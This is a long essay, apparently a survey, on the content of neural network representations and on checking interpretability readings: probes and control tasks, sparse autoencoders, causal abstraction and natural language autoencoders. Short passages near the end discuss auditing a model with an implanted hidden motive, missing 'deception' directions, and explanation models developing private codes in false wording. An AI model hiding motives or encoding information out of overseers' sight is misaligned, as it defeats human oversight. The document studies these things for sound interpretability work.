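Now suppose an analyst studies bank statements and learns to recognise the pattern without looking at the network. The analyst can teach the employee, who then has a method reliable enough to give knowledge and uses it to form 200 true beliefs and no false ones. The employee loses nothing by giving up the "will default" reading, because they can still learn that 75% of the people with the pattern default. The pattern was impossible to select before and is now the best candidate, although the network has not changed.

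Whether people could lose access to a network's contents depends on whether we count only what interpreters know now or also what they could come to know. If only present knowledge counts, the state's content changed when people learned the concept, and would change back if they all forgot it. People could never lose access to a network's contents, because whatever they couldn't think about would not be content. But this removes the worry only by definition, since the bank could still be turning people down because of a spending pattern that nobody was able to describe. If we count what people *could* come to know with enough study, the pattern was the content all along and people had not reached it yet. This version seems better, though it requires a limit on how much study is allowed, and it still rules out any content that no human could ever grasp.

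Cappelen and Dever's own version is more permissive than the table suggests, because it compares whole theories of content. A theory might be chosen because it gives us knowledge through thousands of other states, and it might then assign the unnamed pattern to this one as a side effect. This state could therefore have alien content, provided that people could use the contents of enough of the other states.

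### Could everything be untranslatable?

A more extreme version of the worry is that a network's whole way of representing the world has nothing in common with ours. If Davidson is right, this is not a coherent possibility.

Davidson equates having a *conceptual scheme*, a system of categories for describing the world, with having a language. Two groups share a scheme if they can translate each other's languages, so a completely alien scheme would need a language with no significant part that we could translate. But it is hard to explain what would make such a thing count as a language.

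We might try to identify a language we cannot translate by going through one we can. Perhaps we can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but Plutonian is too different from our language for us to translate ourselves. Davidson asks how we know that the Saturnians are translating. We might think they have told us so, but then we would have to wonder whether we had translated Saturnian correctly.

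Or we might call something a language if it organises the world. Organising a closet means arranging the things in it, so a language that organises the world must pick out things in the world. If it picks out the same things as our language does, we can begin translating from there.

The remaining option is that a scheme *fits* the world, or fits all the evidence anyone could ever have. Davidson argues that this just means the scheme is true. An alien scheme would then be largely true but impossible to translate. To rule this out, he uses the logician Alfred Tarski's test for a theory of truth. For each sentence of a language, the theory must produce a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", where the second half translates the German sentence. Davidson takes this test to be our best account of how we use the concept of truth, and it relies on translation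 into a language we know. He concludes that we don't understand what truth in a language would be apart from translation, so we don't understand "true but untranslatable".

This last step is open to doubt. Tarski's test specifies what *we* must be able to state in order to have a theory of truth for a language. It does not obviously follow that the sentences of a language can be true only if we can state such a theory. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) challenges a different step, using Davidson's own work to argue that there could be alternative schemes even if every language were translatable.

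Even if the argument succeeds, it does not apply to a single unreadable state. Davidson accepts that one language may have words with no equivalent in another, as long as both pick out the same objects and most of the rest translates. The spending pattern is a local gap of this kind, since everyone agrees who the applicants are and which 200 have the pattern.

### Limited minds

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel answered Davidson by comparing minds of different abilities. People who never develop beyond a mental age of nine will never understand some truths that we do. There might be beings as far beyond us as we are beyond these people, and they might understand truths that we never could. Nagel thought it absurdly self-important to suppose that the universe contains only what humans can conceive.

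Edward (2009) objects in *Nagel on Conceivability* that this comparison explains why the idea of truths beyond us is so natural, but does not answer Davidson's reason for rejecting it. Nagel never discusses the argument from Tarski. The objection seems right, because we can say what the nine-year-olds are missing only by stating it in our own language, and nobody is in a position to do that for us.

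Edward has a better example. A child who knows the rules of chess watches a player resign and asks why. The opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves. Both players explain how and demonstrate on the board, but the child can't follow, and tests show that the child will only ever understand the simplest cases. The explanation uses only concepts the child already has, such as king and move. So someone may be unable to understand a truth even though their language can express it. Davidson denied only that there could be truths we can't translate, so he could accept that there are some we could translate but never understand.

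People could lose their understanding of a network in this way even if they had every concept it uses. Cappelen and Dever suggest that SmartCredit's output might mean that *someone* with a certain enormous collection of properties is high risk, rather than referring to Lucie by name. Her data alone fill a list of about 100,000 numbers, and the system may gather more. They expect that such a collection will often be too complex for a human mind, even if we had words for everything in it. Even a complete and correct translation would then be little help to the bank, because no one there could follow it.

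### When translation does not get started

Cappelen and Dever also reply to Quine and Davidson in their later paper on alien content, arguing that radical translation might fail to find a match. We might recognise that a system was acting intelligently, had beliefs and desires, and was sorting objects into categories, yet find that none of our own categories sorted the objects in the same way. This is convincing for particular categories, but Davidson had already allowed that some categories might not match. The failure would count against him only if it extended to most of what the system represents, and then it would be harder to see why we had credited the system with beliefs.

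Cappelen and Dever consider another reply more important, that the method may not apply to AI at all. Radical translation needs a subject that has beliefs and desires, or one that acts rationally or knows things. They think that familiar AI systems have nothing like desires and only loose analogues of beliefs. If so, an interpreter's failure to translate a network would not show that the network lacked content. They add that people might still interpret such a system through *human* desires, since people build it to serve their purposes.

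Chalmers offers a way to weaken this reply by proposing *generalised* propositional attitudes, which do not require a mind. A thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal of 70, whether or not it believes or wants anything. If that is enough for interpretation to begin, Lewis's method could apply to many AI systems, especially those that pursue goals over many steps. A loan-scoring network gives an interpreter much less evidence, because it only turns an application into a score. That score may be all that a generalised belief could explain, and many different beliefs would explain it equally well.

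## Choosing between history, use and the interpreter

The three accounts often agree about an ordinary network that still does the job people trained it for, but they disagree when two networks have the same weights or when somebody changes a network's job or training.

### Four networks

Two teams at a bank train networks on the same 1,000 past borrowers, with the same starting weights and settings. One team wants to imitate the bank's loan officers, so it labels each borrower with the officers' opinion. The other wants to predict defaults, so it takes its labels from repayment records. The officers happened to be right about all 1,000 borrowers, so the two sets of labels are identical and the networks end up with exactly the same weights. Both networks then score new applicants, about whom the officers are sometimes wrong.

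An insurer buys a network that a bank trained on repayment records. The insurer feeds in its own customers' finances and uses the network's score to predict who will make a claim, and the predictions are good.

The next case comes from Cappelen and Dever. Programmers train a network to predict defaults, then start penalising each mistake according to how much money it cost. The network gets worse at spotting defaults in general but better at spotting expensive ones. Finally, they give it no feedback except the state of the bank's finances. Profits rise sharply, but the programmers no longer know what makes the network approve an application. Suppose nobody else can work it out either.

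A bank trains the last network on repayment records once, then retrains it every year on the network's own ratings. If each of ten retrainings changes the ratings of a different 5% of applicants, the final version rates half of them differently from the original, even though no version differs much from the one before.

Here is what each account implies about the states behind these networks' decisions:

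| Network | History | Present use | Interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twins | Officers' opinion in one, default in the other | Default in both | Default in both |
| Insurer's network | Default, at least at first | Insurance claim | Insurance claim |
| Profit-trained network | An unknown property that training favoured | An unknown property that makes its decisions succeed | Nothing, or something people could still learn |
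| Self-trained network | Default, if retraining preserved the link | Whatever explains its remaining success | Default, until the ratings stop being informative |
| *What could restore access* | *Training records* | *Experiments on the network at work* | *A reading that gives people knowledge* |

### What examining the network can reveal

Nobody could tell the twin networks apart by examining them, because they produce the same activations for the same applicant and respond the same way to every intervention. On a historical account, there would still be a fact about which network represents the officers' opinion if the bank lost the paperwork, but no study of the weights could recover it.

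The twins also show that similarity between networks proves little about their content, since the twins are as alike as two networks can be and their contents may still differ. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that large models' representations become more alike because the models are all approaching the same underlying reality. Landau and Keren object that similar internal structure doesn't establish what that structure represents.

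Only some historical theories give the two networks different content. The officers' opinions and the borrowers' behaviour never differed in the training data, so the networks have the same content if content depends only on which properties could be distinguished in training. Their content differs if it also matters where the labels came from, as in Kripke's account of names.

The insurer could restore its access by asking the bank for its records. Even perfect records might not be enough to tell us what the profit-trained network represents. They show that training rewarded decisions that were good for the bank, so perhaps the network's approval means "this loan will be good for the bank". Cappelen and Dever reply by imagining a human adviser whose loan decisions are just as profitable. If we asked what he looked for in an application and he answered "loans that are good for the bank",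 we would feel that he was withholding something. He must be looking for some other property, and the bank's profits are only his reason for looking for it. This seems right, so an investigator would need experiments as well as records.

Records of the self-trained network would have to cover every round of training. Cappelen and Dever discuss a cancer detector that adjusts its own categories as it sees new patients. It might become better than its trainers at detecting cancer, find a medically sounder category than "cancer", or drift into tracking a useless collection of blood measurements. They find it plausible that many questions about whether such outputs are still about the original category have no answer yet, and that the answers will depend on what people decide as they get used to these systems.

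If content depends on present use, the twins have the same content, because they have the same causes, effects and successes in the same office. (Theories that define success by a system's training, as Shea's partly does, might still assign them different contents.) The insurer can then investigate its network by testing it on its own customers. Researchers might also find exactly which property the profit-trained network responds to, and predict every decision from it, but have no concept for thinking about that property. More experiments might not supply one.

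The self-trained network is a harder case because someone has to define success. If success means agreeing with last year's version, the network succeeds 95% of the time, however far it has drifted from the facts about repayment. People could detect that drift by defining success as avoiding bad loans and checking the network against new repayment records.

On the interpreter account, an approval from the profit-trained network can still mean "good for the bank", because people learn something by reading it that way. But if people learn nothing from any reading of the network's middle layers, those layers have no content. The strictest version of this account counts only what people know at present. On that version, if people could read some of the states in those layers before the last change in training and can't now, the states have stopped meaning anything, though it would be natural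 to say that people have lost access to what they mean.

### A theory of content for AI

Cappelen and Dever argue in their paper on alien content that it is a contingent fact which theory of content is true of a group of speakers, so no single account has to be right for everybody. Kripke's theory fits our names partly because we judge that "Aristotle" refers to the man at the start of the chain of uses, even if our descriptions fit someone else better. If people ignored the chain and went by the descriptions, their names would work differently. If the correct theory can differ between human communities, it can also differ between people and AI systems.

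Some theories of human meaning may not apply to AI. Paul Grice argued that what speakers mean depends on what they intend to communicate, so his theory doesn't help with a system that has no intentions. Cappelen and Dever suggest that ordinary English conventions might determine what the language model GPT-3 means by "snow is white". They also consider a stranger theory, in which what GPT-3 means depends on how Common Crawl, the web archive that supplied much of its training text, extracts and stores pages.

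This freedom needs a limit. In one of their examples, Alex claims that a pet rock is saying it's snowing. Beth points out that the rock has no beliefs, intentions or conventions. Alex replies that those matter only for people, and that rocks get their content from the position of their quartz crystals.

To explain what is wrong with Alex's theory, Cappelen and Dever compare content with a recession. A society that lives by barter has no interest rates or unemployment figures, but it could still have a recession if trade slowed down. Everybody needing a haircut wouldn't put it in a recession, because a recession is a slowdown in economic growth, which has nothing to do with haircuts. Similarly, if content is a matter of the conditions under which something is true, a theory of content has to explain how a system comes to have such conditions, and quartz crystals don't explain that.

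But an AI system's content might not involve truth conditions, in which case this test would not help. Cappelen and Dever propose asking instead what content is for, and choosing the theory that lets it do that job. For example, we use names to gather knowledge about distant things that we know imperfectly. Causal chains suit this purpose better than descriptions, which may be wrong, and that is a reason to accept Kripke's theory of names.

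They apply the method to an imaginary AI that helps to guide the world economy. According to the proposed theory, its outputs represent probability distributions over sets of strategies for certain games. The outputs get this content from the simulated games that the AI plays and from how stock indices usually react to its outputs. One purpose of content is to let us assess whether actions and changes of mind are rational, which suggests a way to address doubts that these distributions are contents at all. The AI doesn't act or revise beliefs as people do, but we can assess how well it guides the economy and how well it adjusts itself to spot opportunities. The theory gains support if the proposed contents make the best sense of those assessments.

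The method is reasonable, but it works only if content has a similar enough purpose for us and for the AI. Our purposes depend on facts about us, such as that we perceive things, track them over time and exchange information. Cappelen and Dever think AI systems share enough of this to begin with, because people built them for tasks such as recognising tumours. If the purpose of content turned out to be different, they would ask what explains that purpose, and repeat the question at higher levels until they found something in common. They see no limit in principle to how many times the question could be repeated.

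The choice of theory could matter in practice. A rule that AI systems must not harm people assumes that the systems have a concept of harm. If a system has only an unfamiliar substitute, Cappelen and Dever suggest checking whether facts about human flourishing determine the substitute's content. That check requires a theory of what determines content.

### One general theory

Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, objects to the endless levels, where something makes our words mean what they do, something else makes *that* the thing that determines meaning, and so on forever. If each level really depends on the one above it, meaning depends on an infinite chain, which many philosophers think is impossible. Cappelen and Dever instead treat the endless levels as a practical limit on how much people can investigate.

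Eklund suggests that theories of content differ only in how general they are. A general theory covers every expression of every possible language, while a specific theory covers, say, human names. The general theory covers more cases but doesn't make the specific one true, just as the formula for the area of any triangle doesn't make the formula for right-angled triangles true. On this view, the principle of maximising knowledge is a general theory of content, and it seems to be on a higher level only because more specific theories follow from it.

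Eklund seems right about this. The principle can assign default to the bank's network and claims to the insurer's without any hierarchy, because the two companies can learn different things. Cappelen and Dever consider a similar proposal in a footnote. They suggest combining the separate theories into one that gives different results for different cases, and they doubt that much more than terminology is at stake.

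Eklund also doubts that we need AI to show that theories based on human evolution are too narrow, since Swampman already shows this. Swampman may be the better example, because he is so similar to us that he seems to have thoughts, whereas AI systems might seem to have content only because it is convenient to treat them as if they do. Even if Eklund is right on both points, we still have to choose a general theory, and history, use and interpretation all remain candidates.

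We could try to choose between the theories by checking which one assigns the same contents as successful science. *No Evidential Test for Naturalistic Theories of Content* (2026) challenges two versions of this test. One uses the contents scientists explicitly mention, and the other uses contents philosophers reconstruct from scientific explanations. A difficulty with reconstruction is that two successful explanations may assign different contents to the same state, as the engineer's and the manager's readings of the bank's network did.

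### Letting the explanation decide

Pluralists take this as a reason to stop looking for a single theory. In *Naturalising Representational Content*, Shea (2013) argues that what makes a state represent something may differ between kinds of system, which would explain why every theory works well for some examples and badly for others. To illustrate how content depends on a system's task, he describes a machine that takes two groups of shapes. It cuts each shape into as many pieces as there are shapes in the other group, then merges the pieces in pairs.

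Suppose one group has two shapes with a total area of 10, and another has three shapes with a total area of 6. The machine cuts each group into six pieces and merges them into six shapes with a total area of 16. It has multiplied 2 by 3 if we count the shapes, and added 10 to 6 if we measure the area. According to Shea, the machine is a multiplier if a school uses it to teach multiplication, and an adder if a printer uses it to work out how much ink two patterns need. Even the vehicles differ between the two uses, because the boundaries between shapes matter for multiplication but not for addition.

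Shea still regards content as a real property that the machine has because of how it works and where people have put it. Egan, in *Content is pragmatic*, replies that Shea's later account has to appeal to practical considerations to assign definite contents, which would make content a gloss rather than a real property. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (2025) defends the opposite view, that content is a real part of the explanation in some areas of brain science.

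Pluralism fits the four networks well. If one of the twins turns Lucie down, the other would too, through exactly the same calculation, so the source of their labels can't explain why both would refuse her. To explain that, we need to know what the network responds to now. But suppose Lucie later repays a loan from another bank, and the officers would also have called her high risk. The refusal was an error if the network was built to predict defaults, but not if it was built to imitate the officers, and we can only learn which from the network's history.

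People can therefore have access to what one explanation needs while lacking what another needs. Answers can still be wrong under pluralism, because it is a matter of fact whether the network responds to a property and whether the records contain repayment outcomes.

### Denying that there is any content

Other philosophers think that at least some of this content doesn't exist. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right intentions, and that language models lack those intentions.

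Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with ambiguity. Sita mistakes a piece of sports equipment in a window for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and takes her to mean the sports equipment. What she said is still false because she meant the animal, so her intention counts for more than the interpretation that would make her right. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words. Any string of letters could have had other meanings, so a speaker has to connect it with one set of conventions. For example, "boot" means footwear in Canada but can also mean a car's luggage compartment in Britain. The intention needn't be conscious and can consist in an internal concept that explains why the speaker chose those words.

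They argue that language models don't have such intentions. A model starts with the same list of numbers for "bat" in either sense and is trained only to predict the next piece of text. The same kind of network can be trained on brain scans or proteins, so it has no information that its numbers stand for words.

The point about "bat" is weaker than it looks. The word starts with the same numbers in either sense, but later layers mix in information from the surrounding words, so its activations can differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. If an implicit intention is an internal representation that explains an output, interventions can also provide evidence about whether models have anything similar. The Othello experiments found internal states that controlled the predicted moves, but this is far from showing that a model intends to communicate.

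Hattiangadi and Schoubye also give their own case of identical weights, in which a community speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings. If the community's texts had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on them would plausibly learn the same weights and give the same outputs as one trained on ours. They conclude that the outputs depend on statistical features of the text, not on whether people can understand it.

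A historical theorist can accept all of this and say that the two models mean different things, as the twins do. Cappelen and Dever note that externalists already think two people with the same internal organisation could have different beliefs because one grew up around water and the other around a different clear liquid. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that even in Kripke's theory, someone who picks up a name must intend to use it as others do. A person who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark isn't talking about the emperor. So the disagreement is about whether that intention is essential to reference or just how people happen to achieve it, and the fact that the models have identical weights doesn't settle this.

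Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people learn things from chatbots. If an ant's trail in the sand happened to spell out Sita's sentence, they say, we would naturally read it as if a competent speaker had written it. They call the result *ersatz meaning*, and think we should even choose the reading that is likely to teach us most. This is very close to Cappelen and Dever's principle, except that Hattiangadi and Schoubye consider the meaning a useful pretence.

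Their argument is about outputs, so it would not show that activations lack content. Duede questions whether individual neurons have content, because changing weights elsewhere in a network can change what a neuron contributes. This is a good reason not to give a neuron a fixed meaning, but it is less of a problem for patterns of activity in a network whose weights no longer change. Some sceptics go much further and deny that content has any place in the natural world, which would mean that brains have none either. *Predictive Processing and the Representation Wars* traces this view back to Quine.

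Someone who denies that a network has content could still treat its outputs as evidence. Cappelen and Dever consider a program whose light blinks when it receives a photograph of a stop sign. If the light is reliable, we might use it without saying that it means anything. But training shows only that the program responds to some property that most of the stop signs in its training photographs had and most of the other objects lacked. Imperceptible changes to a photograph can make the program fail, so that property may not reliably indicate a stop sign. To know when to trust the light, we would have to find out what the program responds to, whether or not we call it content.

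## Checking whether a reading of the network is right

Harding's tests for information, use and misrepresentation rely on probes, which can score well without showing much about the network. Other interpretability tools have the same weakness. Before trusting a reading, an investigator needs to know whether the tool would have produced a similar one from a network that had learned nothing, whether a second run would give the same result, and whether a different reading would fit just as well.

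### Tools that succeed on anything

When a probe predicts a property accurately, the activations may contain that property in a usable form, or the probe may be flexible enough to have learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure the second possibility. They trained probes to label each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels, so that "cat" might always count as an adverb, and trained identical probes to predict those labels. A probe can learn the random labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang call predicting the random labels a *control task*, and they define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus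 its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are about equally accurate on the real labels, but the neural network can memorise almost any labels, including random ones, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but much more selective on the second, so the first layer's advantage may have come from making individual words easier to recognise.

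The bank could run a similar check by giving each employer in its records a random label. If a probe predicts those labels as well as it predicts default, it may only be recognising where people work.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still presents control tasks as the baseline for probes, but low selectivity isn't always a bad sign. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe scored 74% on random labels, which would have made it the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't carry information about a random labelling. Activations that identify each word clearly will make any labelling of words easier to learn. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring the length of the shortest message that would convey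 the labels to someone who already has the activations. Memorising the labels makes the message longer, so this measure penalises it without a separate control.

A control is most useful when it targets a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to a correct answer when researchers copy them into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning led to correct answers more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early an activation came. One control shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, so a probe can still use position but nothing else. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

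Sparse autoencoders need a different control because they don't start from a property somebody chose. They return thousands of directions, which a language model usually labels. The model reads the texts in which a direction is most active and writes a short explanation, such as "days of the week". To score the explanation, researchers show a language model more texts with some words marked and ask it to use the explanation to judge which markings are right.

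In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to Pythia, a family of language models, and to copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. The random copies can't do anything useful with language, yet their directions often scored about as well as those of the trained models, especially among the larger models. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers fed a trained model new random numbers for each word, even when a word was repeated.

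That last result suggests how a random network can pass. The network starts from the same numbers whenever the word "Tuesday" occurs, so some direction will probably be active for "Tuesday", and the label "Tuesday" will be correct. But the label describes a regularity in the text that remains detectable after random arithmetic, even without training. This check therefore catches readings that are true but don't describe what the network learned.

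Heap and colleagues found a difference that the scores had missed. Directions in the random networks responded to one or a few words at every depth, whereas those in the trained networks responded to a wider range of words in later layers. A direction that responds to "Tuesday" is therefore poor evidence of learning, much weaker than one that responds to many differently worded threats. In chess, where useful concepts correspond less neatly to single symbols, earlier researchers had found that autoencoders recovered far more from trained networks than from random ones.

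### Running the same tool twice

A sparse autoencoder starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the *seed*. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and the same data and changed only the seed. In an autoencoder with about 131,000 directions, trained on one part of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the directions also appeared with other seeds. They found the same problem in three models and with several autoencoder designs, though an older design was more stable than the one researchers then considered best.

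Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. This fits the view of Williams and colleagues that the best way to divide up a network depends on what researchers want to do. On that view, a direction that appears in only one run isn't a mistake, just as contour lines on a walker's map aren't a mistake even though road maps omit them.

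But the result rules out some common inferences. If an autoencoder finds no direction for deception, that shows little about the model, because an autoencoder trained from another seed might find one. And if a company trains a new autoencoder for each version of its model and finds that most of the old features are gone, the model may not have changed at all, since a new seed alone would have had the same effect.

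Agreement between runs is only modest evidence that a reading is right, because a fault in the method will recur in every run. For example, a method that finds a "Tuesday" direction in a random network could easily find one with every seed.

### Rival explanations that fit equally well

Suppose a neuron in a small network gives a high output only when both of its inputs are high. If "high" means true, the neuron computes "A and B". If "high" means false, its output is false only when both inputs are false, so it computes "A or B". The neuron behaves the same either way, and nobody has decided what "high" means for a neuron in the middle of the network.

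In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked systematically for this kind of ambiguity. They trained networks on Boolean functions, which combine true-or-false inputs using operations such as "and" and "or". The networks were small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation and check which ones passed the field's tests.

More than one reading always fit the network. Several *circuits*, or subsets of the network's parts, could each reproduce what the whole network did, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When the search started from an algorithm instead, several algorithms matched the network under intervention, and one algorithm could match it in several different places.

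This is hard to reconcile with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's claim that there is only one internal explanation to match, although requiring a match at every layer would presumably rule out some rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues point to a framework that requires an explanation to meet several complementary criteria. The networks they studied were tiny, and nobody can list every explanation of a large network, so we don't know whether larger networks have more rival explanations or fewer. A researcher who finds one explanation that passes the tests has little reason to look for another. For example, the Clock explanation of the adding networks had passed its tests before other researchers proposed the Pizza.

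The usual test of whether a network follows a particular algorithm is *causal abstraction*. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it adds the first two and then adds the third. The researcher also proposes a *map*, a rule for translating between the network's activations and the algorithm's subtotal. The researcher runs the network on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 6, then uses the map to replace the subtotal of 3 in the first run with the subtotal of 9 from the second. The network should now output 12, the sum of the new subtotal and the first run's third number, 3.

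Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that this test becomes trivial if the map can be as complicated as we like. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can then be matched with any algorithm. Roughly, a powerful enough map can recover the network's input, compute what the algorithm would do with it, and set activations that lead to the required output. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network, as a flexible probe does when it memorises random labels.

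Most researchers respond by allowing only linear maps, which take weighted sums of the activations and so can do little calculation of their own. They justify this with the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that networks store features as directions. The Othello network supports the restriction, since the reading that linear probes could find, "mine" and "yours", also suited the network better. But the restriction can also exclude something real. In the networks that add on a circle, a weighted sum can give the two coordinates of a point but not its angle, which is the quantity the explanation is about.

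According to Sutter and colleagues, without the linear restriction we have no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for a better fit. They conclude that causal abstraction needs an additional assumption about how networks encode information. A successful test is therefore only as convincing as that assumption. Researchers can at least borrow the idea of a control task, by fitting the same kind of map to an untrained network or to an algorithm they know to be wrong. If the fit is just as good, the original match is very weak evidence that the reading is right.

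### Turning an activation into English

In the methods above, somebody has to propose a reading or label a direction. In May 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced a tool that writes a description of an activation in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two modified copies of the model they want to study:

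1. The model under study processes some text, and the researchers record its activation *h* at one layer, often about two thirds of the way through. They scale *h* to a length of 1.
2. The first copy, the *verbaliser*, receives *h* in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description *z*, usually a few short paragraphs.
3. The second copy, the *reconstructor*, contains only the layers up to the one that produced *h*. It receives the description without the original text and outputs a guess at the activation, R(*z*).
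4. Training adjusts both copies to bring the guess closer to the original.

The *loss*, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is the average squared distance between the two activations:

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns directly from the size and direction of its errors. The verbaliser uses reinforcement learning. It samples descriptions and gets more reward for those that lead to a better reconstruction.

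To report how well this works, the researchers compare the loss with the error from always guessing the average activation, h̄:

Variance explained = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the autoencoder's reconstruction gives an error of 0.15, the variance explained is 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.70, where 1 would be a perfect reconstruction.

This formula doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started training from plain copies of the model, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the variance explained went up. They solved this with a *warm start*, in which another Claude model read hundreds of thousands of pieces of text and guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained both copies on these guesses first,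 which brought the variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8, with a penalty for drifting too far from the style of the warm start.

The team used a rhyme to test whether a description was related to the model's behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked it to complete the couplet. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the verbaliser's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's real activation. The model then ended its line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

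This is much better evidence than a good reconstruction, because the description predicted the effect of an intervention. However, some of the new lines were odd, and replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement worked on an older model, Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had found that the model plans rhymes.

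The descriptions have also led to discoveries that researchers could confirm by other means. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker. This led the team to faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but not the answer. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports a test on a model with an implanted hidden motive. Automated investigators that had the tool, but no access to the training data, found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for investigators without the tool.

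The descriptions also contain many invented details. In the rabbit example, one quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the prompt. Anthropic advises reading the descriptions for recurring themes and confirming anything important by another method.

### A warm start made of falsehoods

In July 2026, other researchers tested how much the descriptions depend on Claude's guesses in the warm start. Using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, they first ended every guess with the Roman senator Cato's demand for the destruction of Carthage. The verbaliser learned to repeat the sentence, but reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps. When they instead had Claude include praise for Carthage throughout the guesses, the praise had almost disappeared after 200 steps. A description has limited space, and praise for Carthage doesn't help the reconstructor tell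 one activation from another.

The researchers then asked Claude to make every statement in its guesses false. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. The researchers trained one autoencoder on these false guesses and another on ordinary ones. A language model then judged what share of the claims in each autoencoder's descriptions was *plausible*, meaning true of the text that the model being studied had processed.

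| | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders ended up almost equally good at reconstruction, but one produced about eleven times as many plausible claims as the other. Reinforcement learning also reduced the ordinary autoencoder's share of plausible claims by nearly two thirds.

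The first of the researchers' two explanations is that a few true details account for most of the result. Even when Claude was trying to write only falsehoods, it nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. Lin and Chanin (2026) also note in *Natural Language Autoencoders* that, in the versions they used, the last paragraph of a description is about the word at that position, while the earlier paragraphs describe the wider context. When the researchers trained an autoencoder on only the last paragraph of Claude's ordinary guesses, it still reached 0.67.

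The second explanation is that false claims can carry information if they vary with the text in a regular way. If Claude tends to invent a fishing village when the text is about crafts and a railway when it is about law, a reconstructor can learn to read "fishing village" as a code for crafts.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) gives both explanations some independent support. Dingeto took descriptions from an autoencoder that Anthropic had released for the same Qwen model, replaced one specific claim at a time with a false one, and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. It got worse for only about 2% of the claims, which is a minimum for the share that matter, because the test often misses claims that do. Paraphrasing the descriptions did little damage to the reconstruction, but hiding their content words made it much worse, so it seemed to depend on the general topic.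 In small artificial settings where the truth was known exactly, however, every pair with standard training developed a private code, in which the reconstructor relied on false wording that was of little use to a second, separately trained reconstructor.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. It is much weaker evidence against a code in which false topics stand for true ones, because a false topic such as "fishing village" would remain after all three changes.

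The false-start test has limits. The researchers used one small, fairly old model and a fifth as much text as Anthropic had used for that model. Their ordinary autoencoder was also poor. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 explained less of the variance (0.61), yet its claims about themes were plausible 64% of the time and its claims about specific details 24% of the time. Even a claim that is true of the text may be false about what the model was doing with it.

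Later results suggest that the size of the training set isn't the main problem. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined four autoencoders that Anthropic released. For Qwen2.5-7B, the text either directly contradicted or did not support 93% of the claims in the explanations, and even for two much larger models the figure was 76%. When Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders on three models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

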